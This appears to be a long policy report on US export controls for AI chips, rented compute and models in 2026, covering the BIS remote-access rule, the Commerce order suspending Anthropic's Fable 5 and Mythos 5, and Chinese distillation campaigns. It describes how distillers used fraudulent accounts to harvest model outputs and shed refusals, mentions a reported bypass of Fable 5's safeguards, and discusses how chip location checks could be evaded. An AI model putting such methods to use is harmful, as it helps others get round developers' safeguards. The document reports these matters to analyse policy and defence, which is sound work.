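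But a seller loses revenue whenever it turns away a customer, so it has little reason to look hard for evidence that would force it to do so. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued repeatedly that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States, so the company was enforcing a policy he opposed. Server makers and dealers who resell Nvidia's chips also do not have to follow its list. They can keep supplying a customer that Nvidia has dropped, and that customer may never have dealt with Nvidia directly.

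A seller can therefore do the first check, but someone else must be able to verify it. Banks similarly screen their own customers for money laundering, but they must keep records and face penalties if they ignore warning signs. BIS took much the same approach in its new rule, which gives sellers more to check and makes it harder for them to defend themselves by claiming ignorance.

### The rule of November 2026

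The Bureau of Industry and Security released the text of the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the aim as stopping companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries from using American chips remotely to train advanced models.

The main provision applies to foreign data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre if it knows that the site gives, or will give, such companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the combined computing speed, in TPP, of all the chips the companies can use. The National Law Review puts the H100's TPP at 15,832, so a data centre can offer these companies up to 757 H100s without exceeding the limit. With Nvidia's newer chips, 334 B200s or four GB300 racks are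 enough to reach it.

Suppose a Japanese company has 2,000 H100s in one data centre and rents 757 of them to a developer in Hangzhou. Those chips total 11,984,824 TPP, and the new provision does not require a licence. If the developer rents one more chip, the total rises to 12,000,656 and the Japanese company needs a licence, even though it bought all its chips years ago and ships nothing. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Japan. The other 1,242 chips don't count as long as their users have no connection with a restricted company.

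BIS counts "linked data centres" together, so the operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the rental between two sites that share work over a network. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the control also covers customers outside China who train or supply models for Chinese customers. The developer therefore cannot avoid the control by hiring a Singaporean company to rent the chips and train a model for it.

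Chips for a smaller data centre could need a licence at a lower level of remote use. BIS now says its 2023 rule has always covered chips exported for a data centre where a restricted company is the "primary" remote user, with more than half of the computing power. If the Japanese site had only 1,000 H100s, the Hangzhou developer's 757 would be more than half, and on BIS's reading the exporter would have needed a licence if the chips were meant for that use.

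The limit is low for training but high enough for many other uses. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, 757 H100s would take about 13 months to do the 10²⁵ operations that Cunningham estimates for LongCat 2.0. The same chips could run a finished model for many customers, or adapt an existing one. A Chinese company could also rent 757 chips from each of several unconnected data centres, which would help it serve users but not train one large model. To keep all 1.1 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress thinks China rents, Chinese companies would need to spread them over more than 1,400 unconnected sites.

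### Who has to check, and who is exempt

A chip supplier must now obtain a data centre's own checks on its renters, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that suppliers must also warn buyers that a later change of use may need a licence.

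BIS requires the separate licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil whatever the chips are for, because it considers the risk of diversion there too high. It reviews applications case by case and weighs how well each country enforces its own controls, according to The National Law Review (2026). The exemption for American-owned buyers applies only if the supplier reports each month what it shipped, how much and to whom.

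That exemption does not lift the limit on rentals. An American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, but it needs one to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP of them to Chinese companies. The rule does not apply to data centres in the United States, because their chips have not been exported. The National Law Review notes that it does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips there. However, American investigators can inspect a data centre in Virginia more easily than one in Johor.

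BIS also excludes computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for shops and social media. This matters to companies such as TikTok's parent, ByteDance, which uses data centre capacity in Johor. The exclusion does not cover systems that generate text, images or software, so a cluster used both to rank videos and to train a chatbot would lose it. The exclusion also requires a report to BIS.

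Data centres that already supplied significant computing power to restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS does not define "significant", though A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to assume that it includes anything above 12,000,000 TPP. WilmerHale says BIS also does not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift. An operator that misses the deadline risks losing future supplies of chips, but it is less clear that continuing to serve restricted companies would itself be illegal.

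### Whether BIS had the power to do this

Congress gave BIS authority over exports of goods, software and technology, and renting out computing power does not obviously involve exporting any of these. BIS had supported a bill to fill this gap, the Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025. The House has passed it, but WilmerHale reported on 18 November that it had not become law. A court could take BIS's earlier support for the bill as a sign that BIS did not think it already had the power to control such rentals.

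BIS can answer that it still regulates chips, and that the new rule only restricts what their owners may do with them. Export law has long controlled some goods according to their use. This argument is strongest when a supplier ships new chips to a data centre it knows will exceed the limit, and weaker when a foreign operator imported its chips lawfully and only later found a Chinese customer.

BIS's claims about earlier rentals are more contentious, and Morrison Foerster calls them "contestable". A company that relied on the agency's old advice would have good reason to object. BIS advises companies that broke the 2023 rule, as the agency now interprets it, to report themselves, so such a company would also have to decide whether to report rentals it had believed were legal.

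### Reactions and changes since

Singapore said it was studying the details of new US rules on AI chip exports, which could affect the whole region's data centre boom (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). A government spokesperson called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

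Malaysia told its data centres to comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). It had already begun in July 2025 to require permits for exporting American AI chips or moving them through the country, according to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*. Shortly before BIS acted, Malaysia's trade minister also said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. These measures could give BIS information that American sellers lack. Malaysia has a strong reason to cooperate, because BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

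Investors expected the rule to hurt Malaysian data centre builders, and shares in two of them fell by nearly 20% the next day, according to NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries*. An analyst quoted there said an earlier American chip rule had delayed new projects by six to seven months. Some of the harm will fall on companies that have no Chinese customers but must now wait for licences.

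In Washington, the rule's origin attracted as much attention as its content. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), had never seen a BIS rule before this one that BIS had not written. The agency must still interpret the rule, process licences and investigate violations. The terms may change, since BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. In early December, Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) still described the same limit and five countries.

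### Chips that prove where they are

Location verification would let BIS or a seller check whether a chip is still in the country to which it was sold. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a coded message to which only that chip can produce the correct reply, and times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Johor can take only a few milliseconds, but if the chip were in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres away, it would take at least 38 milliseconds.

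A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a distant chip cannot appear to be nearby unless someone extracts its secret code and uses it to reply from a closer place. Slow networks can make a chip that is where it should be look too far away. A chip that is switched off or disconnected cannot reply, so inspectors would have to visit the site.

The Chip Security Act would require such tracking or inventory checks. The plan to attach it to the annual defence bill improved its chances of passing, but it was not yet law in early December 2026.

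In December 2025, Nvidia described tracking software it had developed. Customers can choose to install it to monitor their chips, including where they are. An honest cloud company might use it to find stolen equipment, but a smuggler would not install it. The software could still help if suppliers required it as a condition of sale and treated a missing report as a warning sign. Nvidia would then again be checking its own customers, so BIS would need access to the results.

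The company opposes compulsory "kill switches" and hidden access, arguing that hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. This objection is strong against a device that can shut a chip down remotely, but weaker against a timed question and answer, which reveals roughly how far away the chip is and does not control it. Even so, any added code can have flaws.

A foreign government may also not want an American company to know where its most sensitive computers are. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that the chip had them. Buyers who fear surveillance may choose Huawei's chips instead, at least where those are good enough. The costs include running trusted servers, securing the codes and investigating false alarms, and honest buyers would bear part of them. The method would also miss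 many chips already sold, unless a software update could add it.

Even perfect location verification would detect only diversion. A chip in a licensed Malaysian data centre could correctly report its location while a company in Shanghai used it remotely to train a model. BIS would still depend on the operator's customer records, and on someone willing to check them, to discover that use.

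## Export controls applied to the models themselves

Controls on chips and rented computing power limit what foreign developers can build, but they do not stop an American company from offering a finished model abroad. The US government has twice tried to control such models directly. In January 2025 BIS put the weights of the most advanced closed models on its control list, but it never enforced the listing. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use two of its models, and withdrew the requirement 18 days later.

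### Weights, access and knowledge

Licensing suits chips fairly well, because the seller no longer has a chip after selling it and BIS can work out the chip's speed from its design.

Weights are harder to license because they are easy to copy. Kimi K3's weights take up about 2.8 terabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under 40 minutes, and the sender keeps the original. A licence requirement can still work when a large developer wants to put a copy on servers in Frankfurt, since such a company will usually ask permission and keep records. But BIS cannot count the copies afterwards or tell from the file what the model can do. Somebody has to test the model, and the developer can make it more capable with further training after BIS has granted the licence.

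When a customer in Toronto uses a model that runs in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia and only the questions and answers cross the border. The provider can cut the customer off at any time, but often does not know who the customer is. A chip company can investigate each large buyer, but a popular model may have hundreds of millions of users, many of whom reach it through another company's software that sends requests automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that a control on access can extend to these hidden connections. The developer may know which company sent a request but not which employee made it.

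Third, a government can control knowledge. If a company in Seattle shows controlled technology or source code to a Canadian engineer in the same office, BIS treats this as a "deemed export" to Canada, even though nothing has left the country. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States. Chipmakers have long needed deemed-export licences for foreign staff who work on controlled designs. The rule is harder to apply to AI research, where engineers from many countries share methods daily and officials cannot reverse a disclosure after it happens.

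The burden grows if using a model counts as receiving technology. A Canadian employee can use an H100 in Texas without a licence, because using a machine does not normally transfer the knowledge of how to make it. If using an AI model were treated differently, every employer would have to check employees' citizenship before giving them accounts. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes law firms having to decide which staff may use which tools by citizenship rather than by role.

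### The listing of closed weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to the control list, as ECCN 4E091. That threshold is ten times Cunningham's estimate of the computation used to train LongCat 2.0, and about 8,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would take a year to reach it. Developers would have needed a licence to send such weights to most of the world, though exceptions covered many companies based in the United States and allied countries.

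The Bureau of Industry and Security also tried to cover model weights that did not originate with American companies. A companion foreign direct product rule applied to some models that developers trained abroad on controlled chips. The bureau's *AI Diffusion Rule* also gave cloud companies a new warning sign to look for, namely providing computing services to help train a model covered by 4E091 for a company based in certain countries. Without that warning sign, a foreign company could have rented chips in Virginia, trained a model there and taken the weights home.

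BIS chose training computation because a developer can calculate it before anyone tests the model. But such a threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a developer could match the original 10²⁶-operation model with 10²⁵ operations after about two years, and the listing would not cover the new model. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, this would take about 15 months. BIS would have had to keep lowering the threshold to keep restricting models of the same capability.

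The listing did not apply to published weights. The EAR generally do not cover published information, and a licence requirement cannot keep a file from the Chinese government once anyone can download it. As a result, a developer that needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could post them for the whole world without one. The exemption makes some sense if the aim is to protect secrets that companies want to keep, but it offers no protection against a company that chooses to publish a dangerous model.

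On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. According to GAO, the congressional audit office, Commerce explained that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department had formally rescinded it. The law firm Pillsbury reports that GAO also concluded that the instruction not to enforce was itself a rule, which the Congressional Review Act required Commerce to send to Congress. Commerce had not sent it.

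ECCN 4E091 stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule deleted it, and Holland & Knight adds that the companion rule for foreign-trained weights was removed too. BIS did not replace either one. If an American developer now stores its best closed model in a data centre in Riyadh, the chips there may need a licence, but no entry on the control list covers the weights themselves. Broader restrictions on embargoed countries and military users could still apply.

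### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had safeguards that made it suitable for general release, according to Greenberg Traurig, while Mythos 5 had some of them lifted and went only to selected organisations.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 June, shortly after releasing both. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter because it informs one company that it needs a licence for something the general rules may not cover. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce fairly regularly sends such letters to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular Chinese customers, often before it publishes a broader restriction.

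Lutnick's letter was much broader. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he forbade Anthropic to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban also covered foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

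Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone, though its other models stayed available. The measure was aimed at foreigners, but it also cut off every American customer from both models, along with businesses and government agencies in allied countries. According to InfoQ (2026), David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety problem and return Fable to general release "as soon as possible".

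After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) states that there were over 100 of these, all American companies or federal agencies. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Commerce was in effect now approving organisations instead of restricting access by nationality, which is closer to how it licenses chips and much easier for a provider to apply.

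The second letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026), so Fable 5 remained unavailable for longer than Mythos 5, even though it had stronger safeguards. Commerce may have trusted a short list of known Mythos 5 users more than safeguards that had to hold against the general public.

Lutnick withdrew both controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. According to Bove, Anthropic also promised to give federal testers its frontier models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to develop a common scale for rating weaknesses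 in safeguards.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick wrote that there was an unacceptable risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern using the models or obtaining them through diversion, according to Freifeld at Reuters. InfoQ reports that the order came after Amazon's security team warned the White House about a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

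The government had reason to be concerned. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Anthropic had said an earlier version of Mythos found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic had also caught Chinese state-backed spies using its coding agent in 2025, so foreign intelligence services were clearly able to get access to its products. The company considered the capability sensitive enough to restrict Mythos 5 to selected organisations. If the safeguards on Fable 5 failed, anyone with an account could use that capability, and a government that believed this had happened could not wait months to write a public rule.

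In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed that the evidence justified a shutdown. It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the demonstration showed. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours before release. Anthropic argued that no developer could offer perfect safeguards, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop the release of new frontier models. It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

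Whether the order was proportionate depends largely on how Fable 5 compares with other models. If a foreign intelligence service could get the same help from GPT-5.5, closing Fable 5 would barely delay that service, while American defenders would lose a tool at once. If Fable 5 could do considerably more, even a partial failure of its safeguards would be serious. Anthropic had seen the report that it believed was behind the order, but it had a commercial interest in calling the problem minor. Commerce did not publish evidence that would let outsiders judge.

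The secrecy also encouraged suspicion about the administration's motives. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Just Security reports speculation that the administration had singled Anthropic out, but offers no proof. Commerce could have answered this suspicion by saying which capabilities concerned it and applying the same test to other developers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that BIS could do this by publishing technical limits in its control list's holding category for newly identified items, where every developer could see them.

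### Is a model "technology"?

Mayer Brown identify two legal grounds in the letter of 12 June. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use. Either ground supports the order only if the model is something BIS can control and giving someone access to it counts as an export.

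The Act defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of another item. A blueprint for a missile engine clearly qualifies because it shows how to build the engine. Mayer Brown object that the letter did not identify which controlled items Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are necessary to develop, produce or use. The EAR's definition includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, long before systems like these existed.

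The Commerce Department could argue that a model able to write working exploits supplies information for developing other software. It could also classify the model itself as software, since the Export Administration Regulations cover most unpublished American software. That would make it easier to show its authority over the model, but harder to show that a user abroad receives an export, because software used remotely stays on the server.

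### Is access an export?

BIS addressed remote use of software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown, BIS consistently held that using cloud software from abroad is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies relied on the opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026. Congress's work on the Remote Access Security Act also suggests that existing export controls do not cover such use.

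The government's best answer is that an AI model differs from the software BIS had in mind in those years. An accounting program returns the customer's own figures in a new form, but a model can produce technical information the customer never had. If it sends working attack code to a user in another country, something of value has crossed the border even though the weights have not. This could justify controlling certain answers, but it is a weaker basis for requiring a licence before a Canadian lawyer asks the model to summarise a contract. Mayer Brown says the letter can be read narrowly, to mean that Commerce was concerned with dangerous outputs and did not intend to claim authority over AI models in general.

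Advisory opinions do not bind a court, but they are good evidence of how the agency understood the word "export". The order seems hardest to defend on this point. The June letter involved no hardware, so Commerce could not argue that it was only regulating chips, as it can for the remote-access rule of November 2026. That rule also gives Commerce a new power to send "is informed" letters, according to WilmerHale.

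### Can a military-intelligence rule cover the whole world?

Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for seeing a risk, but say it is unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

Commerce can argue that a narrower order would have failed. A Chinese officer can open an account through a company in Canada, and Anthropic cannot easily tell that customer from a genuine Canadian one. The section mentions diversion for this reason. But the same argument would apply to almost any online service, because sellers find it hard to identify their users. It is also unclear why this risk required Anthropic to shut out its own foreign employees, whose identities it knew and whom it could have checked individually.

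The other ground, on emerging technologies, does not require a link to military intelligence, but it raises a procedural question. In a letter of 18 June, members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. They also asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). If he is right, a Commerce secretary can quickly take an American product off the world market without review by other agencies.

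### The Legion case

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction.

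Legion claims that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other law allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Act exempts export control decisions from most of the judicial review that government agencies ordinarily face, so a company that argues only that BIS acted unreasonably will probably fail. It has a better chance if it can show that Congress never gave BIS the power.

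Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and no court is known to have ruled on whether it was lawful. Judges usually dismiss a case when the dispute has ended. Legion could argue that its dispute continues because Commerce expressly kept the option of reimposing the controls. Until a court decides, developers have to assume that they might receive a similar letter and would need to comply before they could challenge it in court.

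### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Before AI models, the United States tried to control encryption, which people can also copy and send over a network. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions rules to the Commerce Department by executive order. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited that order among its authorities for the AI Diffusion Rule.

Published material was a problem for export controls on encryption from the start. In 1994 the State Department allowed the engineer Philip Karn to export a textbook containing encryption source code, but not a disk with the same code. The following year MIT Press published the code of PGP, a popular encryption program, as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version to obtain a working copy without breaking American law. The export control listing for model weights avoided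 this inconsistency by exempting published weights in any form.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician and former Berkeley graduate student, challenged the encryption rules because he could not post his encryption program online without a licence. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him, two to one. The majority held that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint on speech. The ruling has limited legal force because the court withdrew it a few months later to rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing could take place. From January 2000, companies could export most retail encryption products after a single technical review, and programmers could post source code online if they notified the government.

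Commercial pressure contributed as much as the courts to the relaxation of encryption controls. American companies had been selling weakened versions of their products abroad, often with 40-bit keys, while foreign competitors sold stronger ones. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1997 a graduate student found one in under four hours with a network of university computers. Like the 10²⁶ threshold for AI, the 40-bit limit seemed reasonable when officials chose it but soon became outdated. The effects differ, however, because encryption products under the limit became too weak to be useful, while AI models under a fixed limit become more capable.

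The comparison is strongest for open-weight models. Their developers want to publish, anyone can copy the result, and a licence requirement would restrain publication much as the encryption rules did. But Bernstein's argument may not apply even to these models. Programmers can read source code, but nobody can read an idea in a list of trillions of weights, so a court might decide that weights are more like a machine than an essay.

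The comparison with encryption software works less well for a closed model that users reach over the internet. Anthropic was selling a service and had no wish to publish its weights. It could switch the service off worldwide in an evening, which nobody could have done to PGP. A skilled programmer could write a strong encryption program from published mathematics, but building a rival to Fable 5 takes hundreds of millions of dollars and many chips. Foreign alternatives therefore appear more slowly than they did in the 1990s. They trail by about seven months on Epoch AI's index, so a control on access could deny foreign users the best models for a while if the other American developers were under the same control.

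## Distillation and open-weight release

Governments and developers have much less control over distillation and open-weight release than over chip exports and hosted models. A licensing officer can refuse a shipment of chips, and Anthropic can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. But a company can distil a competitor's model by asking it questions and training its own model on the answers, and this can resemble ordinary customer use. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, and the company cannot recall them.

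### What distillation copies

To distil one model (the teacher) into another (the student), a developer writes many questions or tasks, collects the teacher's answers, discards the poor ones and trains the student to imitate the rest. If the teacher writes out its reasoning, the student can learn the steps as well as the result. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts, and the developer uses the grades for further training.

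Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small distillation project in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, assembled 10,750 bilingual examples and used these to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Reuters found their paper in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which NDTV reported in *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

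Distillation saves computing power because the student model does not have to find good answers by itself. A model that learns by trial and error may fail many times for each success. One answer from a teacher model can replace all those attempts, and the developer can reuse it in later training runs.

Distillation does not replace the first stage of training. If a developer collected 13 million answers of 2,000 tokens each, the total would be 26 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 35 trillion in Cunningham's calculation for LongCat 2.0. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, the answers would cost about $390,000. They are useful mainly in post-training, where a small amount of good material can teach a model to apply what it has already learned.

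Skills visible in the teacher's answers, such as how to divide up a programming task, are the easiest to copy. A student model learns little about subjects the questions didn't cover, and it may be too small to learn everything its teacher can do. The teacher's safeguards may also be lost, since someone who wants a capability has little reason to collect examples of refusals. Just Security mentions research suggesting that distilled models can keep substantial capabilities while losing some of the original constraints on use.

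### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy American models. Mahmood described the memo in written testimony to the committee that April.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that three Chinese developers held over 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use. It says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax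 switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In an April memo to federal agencies, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios also accused actors based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July he accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3.

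The NSA, CISA and FBI followed in September with a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies say that these companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

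Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek copied several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But those models include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates they give are wrong for at least some of the American models. They also say Moonshot used "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was available for a few days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so Fable 5 could have influenced only the last stages of K3's training.

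Outsiders cannot check the account records behind these claims. The Reuters review is independent evidence that Chinese researchers openly and routinely train models on the outputs of American models, and that companies have built software to automate the process. It also found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but found no written government instruction to companies to copy American models. None of this establishes fraud, since many of the documents are published papers.

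When American officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials answered that it is a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that by September China was threatening "countermeasures" if Washington tried to constrain its models.

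### How much of China's progress it explains

The same official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several. Fedasiuk (2026) agrees with them in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, attributing the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in its trial-and-error training. He expects that stopping distillation would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress.

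Anthropic's own numbers fit that view in DeepSeek's case. The 150,000 exchanges are about 1% of the total, which seems too few to be the core of a development strategy, although DeepSeek may have copied more from other companies. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are much stronger evidence of reliance on distillation.

Anthropic also argues that much of China's progress comes from copied capabilities, and that people are wrong to take it as proof that chip controls do not work. It adds that large-scale copying itself requires advanced chips. A Chinese developer needs chips to train the student model, but the teacher model generates its answers on the American company's chips, so distillation lets the developer benefit from computing power it could not buy. By July, Anthropic was citing distillation as a reason for tighter export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic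 calls for extending lead*). Tighter controls would also hamper Anthropic's competitors.

### What companies and Congress have done about it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about suspected copying in the spring, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. By comparing records, companies may spot a campaign that would look harmless to any one of them. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on some kinds of account and is working on ways to make its outputs less useful for training.

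The security agencies recommend that companies subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers. This could spoil a training set without alerting the person collecting it, but customers wrongly suspected of copying would also get worse answers without knowing why.

Fedasiuk considers an outright ban on distillation unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. American developers distil both their own models and Chinese open-weight ones. He thinks the government should punish industrial-scale fraud but not restrict distillation itself.

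A House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, takes a similar approach. It would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models, and to consider adding them to the Entity List or sanctioning them under a 1977 emergency powers law. The bill was apparently not yet law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. A second bill, introduced on 22 October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards against them. It went to the House science committee, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before the new Congress meets in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

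The Entity List would probably do little here by itself. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, was already on the list when it released its strongest models in 2026. A listing restricts what exporters may send to a company, and BIS has long held that using software over the internet is not an export. Financial sanctions could hurt more, because they can stop Americans from doing business with a company at all. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened such sanctions in July.

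### How far open-weight models trail

Testers measure an open-weight model's lag by counting the months between its release and that of the earliest closed model that performed as well. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed models on its general index by an average of four months since January. Its seven-month average for Chinese models covers a different period, going back to 2023.

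In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Britain's AI Security Institute measured only cyber skills, using two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. In the second, they had to carry out long attacks on simulated networks. The institute estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

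The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also measures general ability. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In a later assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, CAISI (2026) found that the model matched an American model from December 2025 in general ability and one from February 2026 in cyber ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives two more estimates from the autumn, one based on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

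| Tester and skill | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | Leading models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, general ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
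| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | Open-weight models | About 7 months |

The same model can be four months behind on one skill and nearly seven on another. Developers choose which skills to train, and distillation widens the differences because a copier collects answers only for the skills it wants. A short lag in hacking is therefore weak evidence of a short lag in biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber tests.

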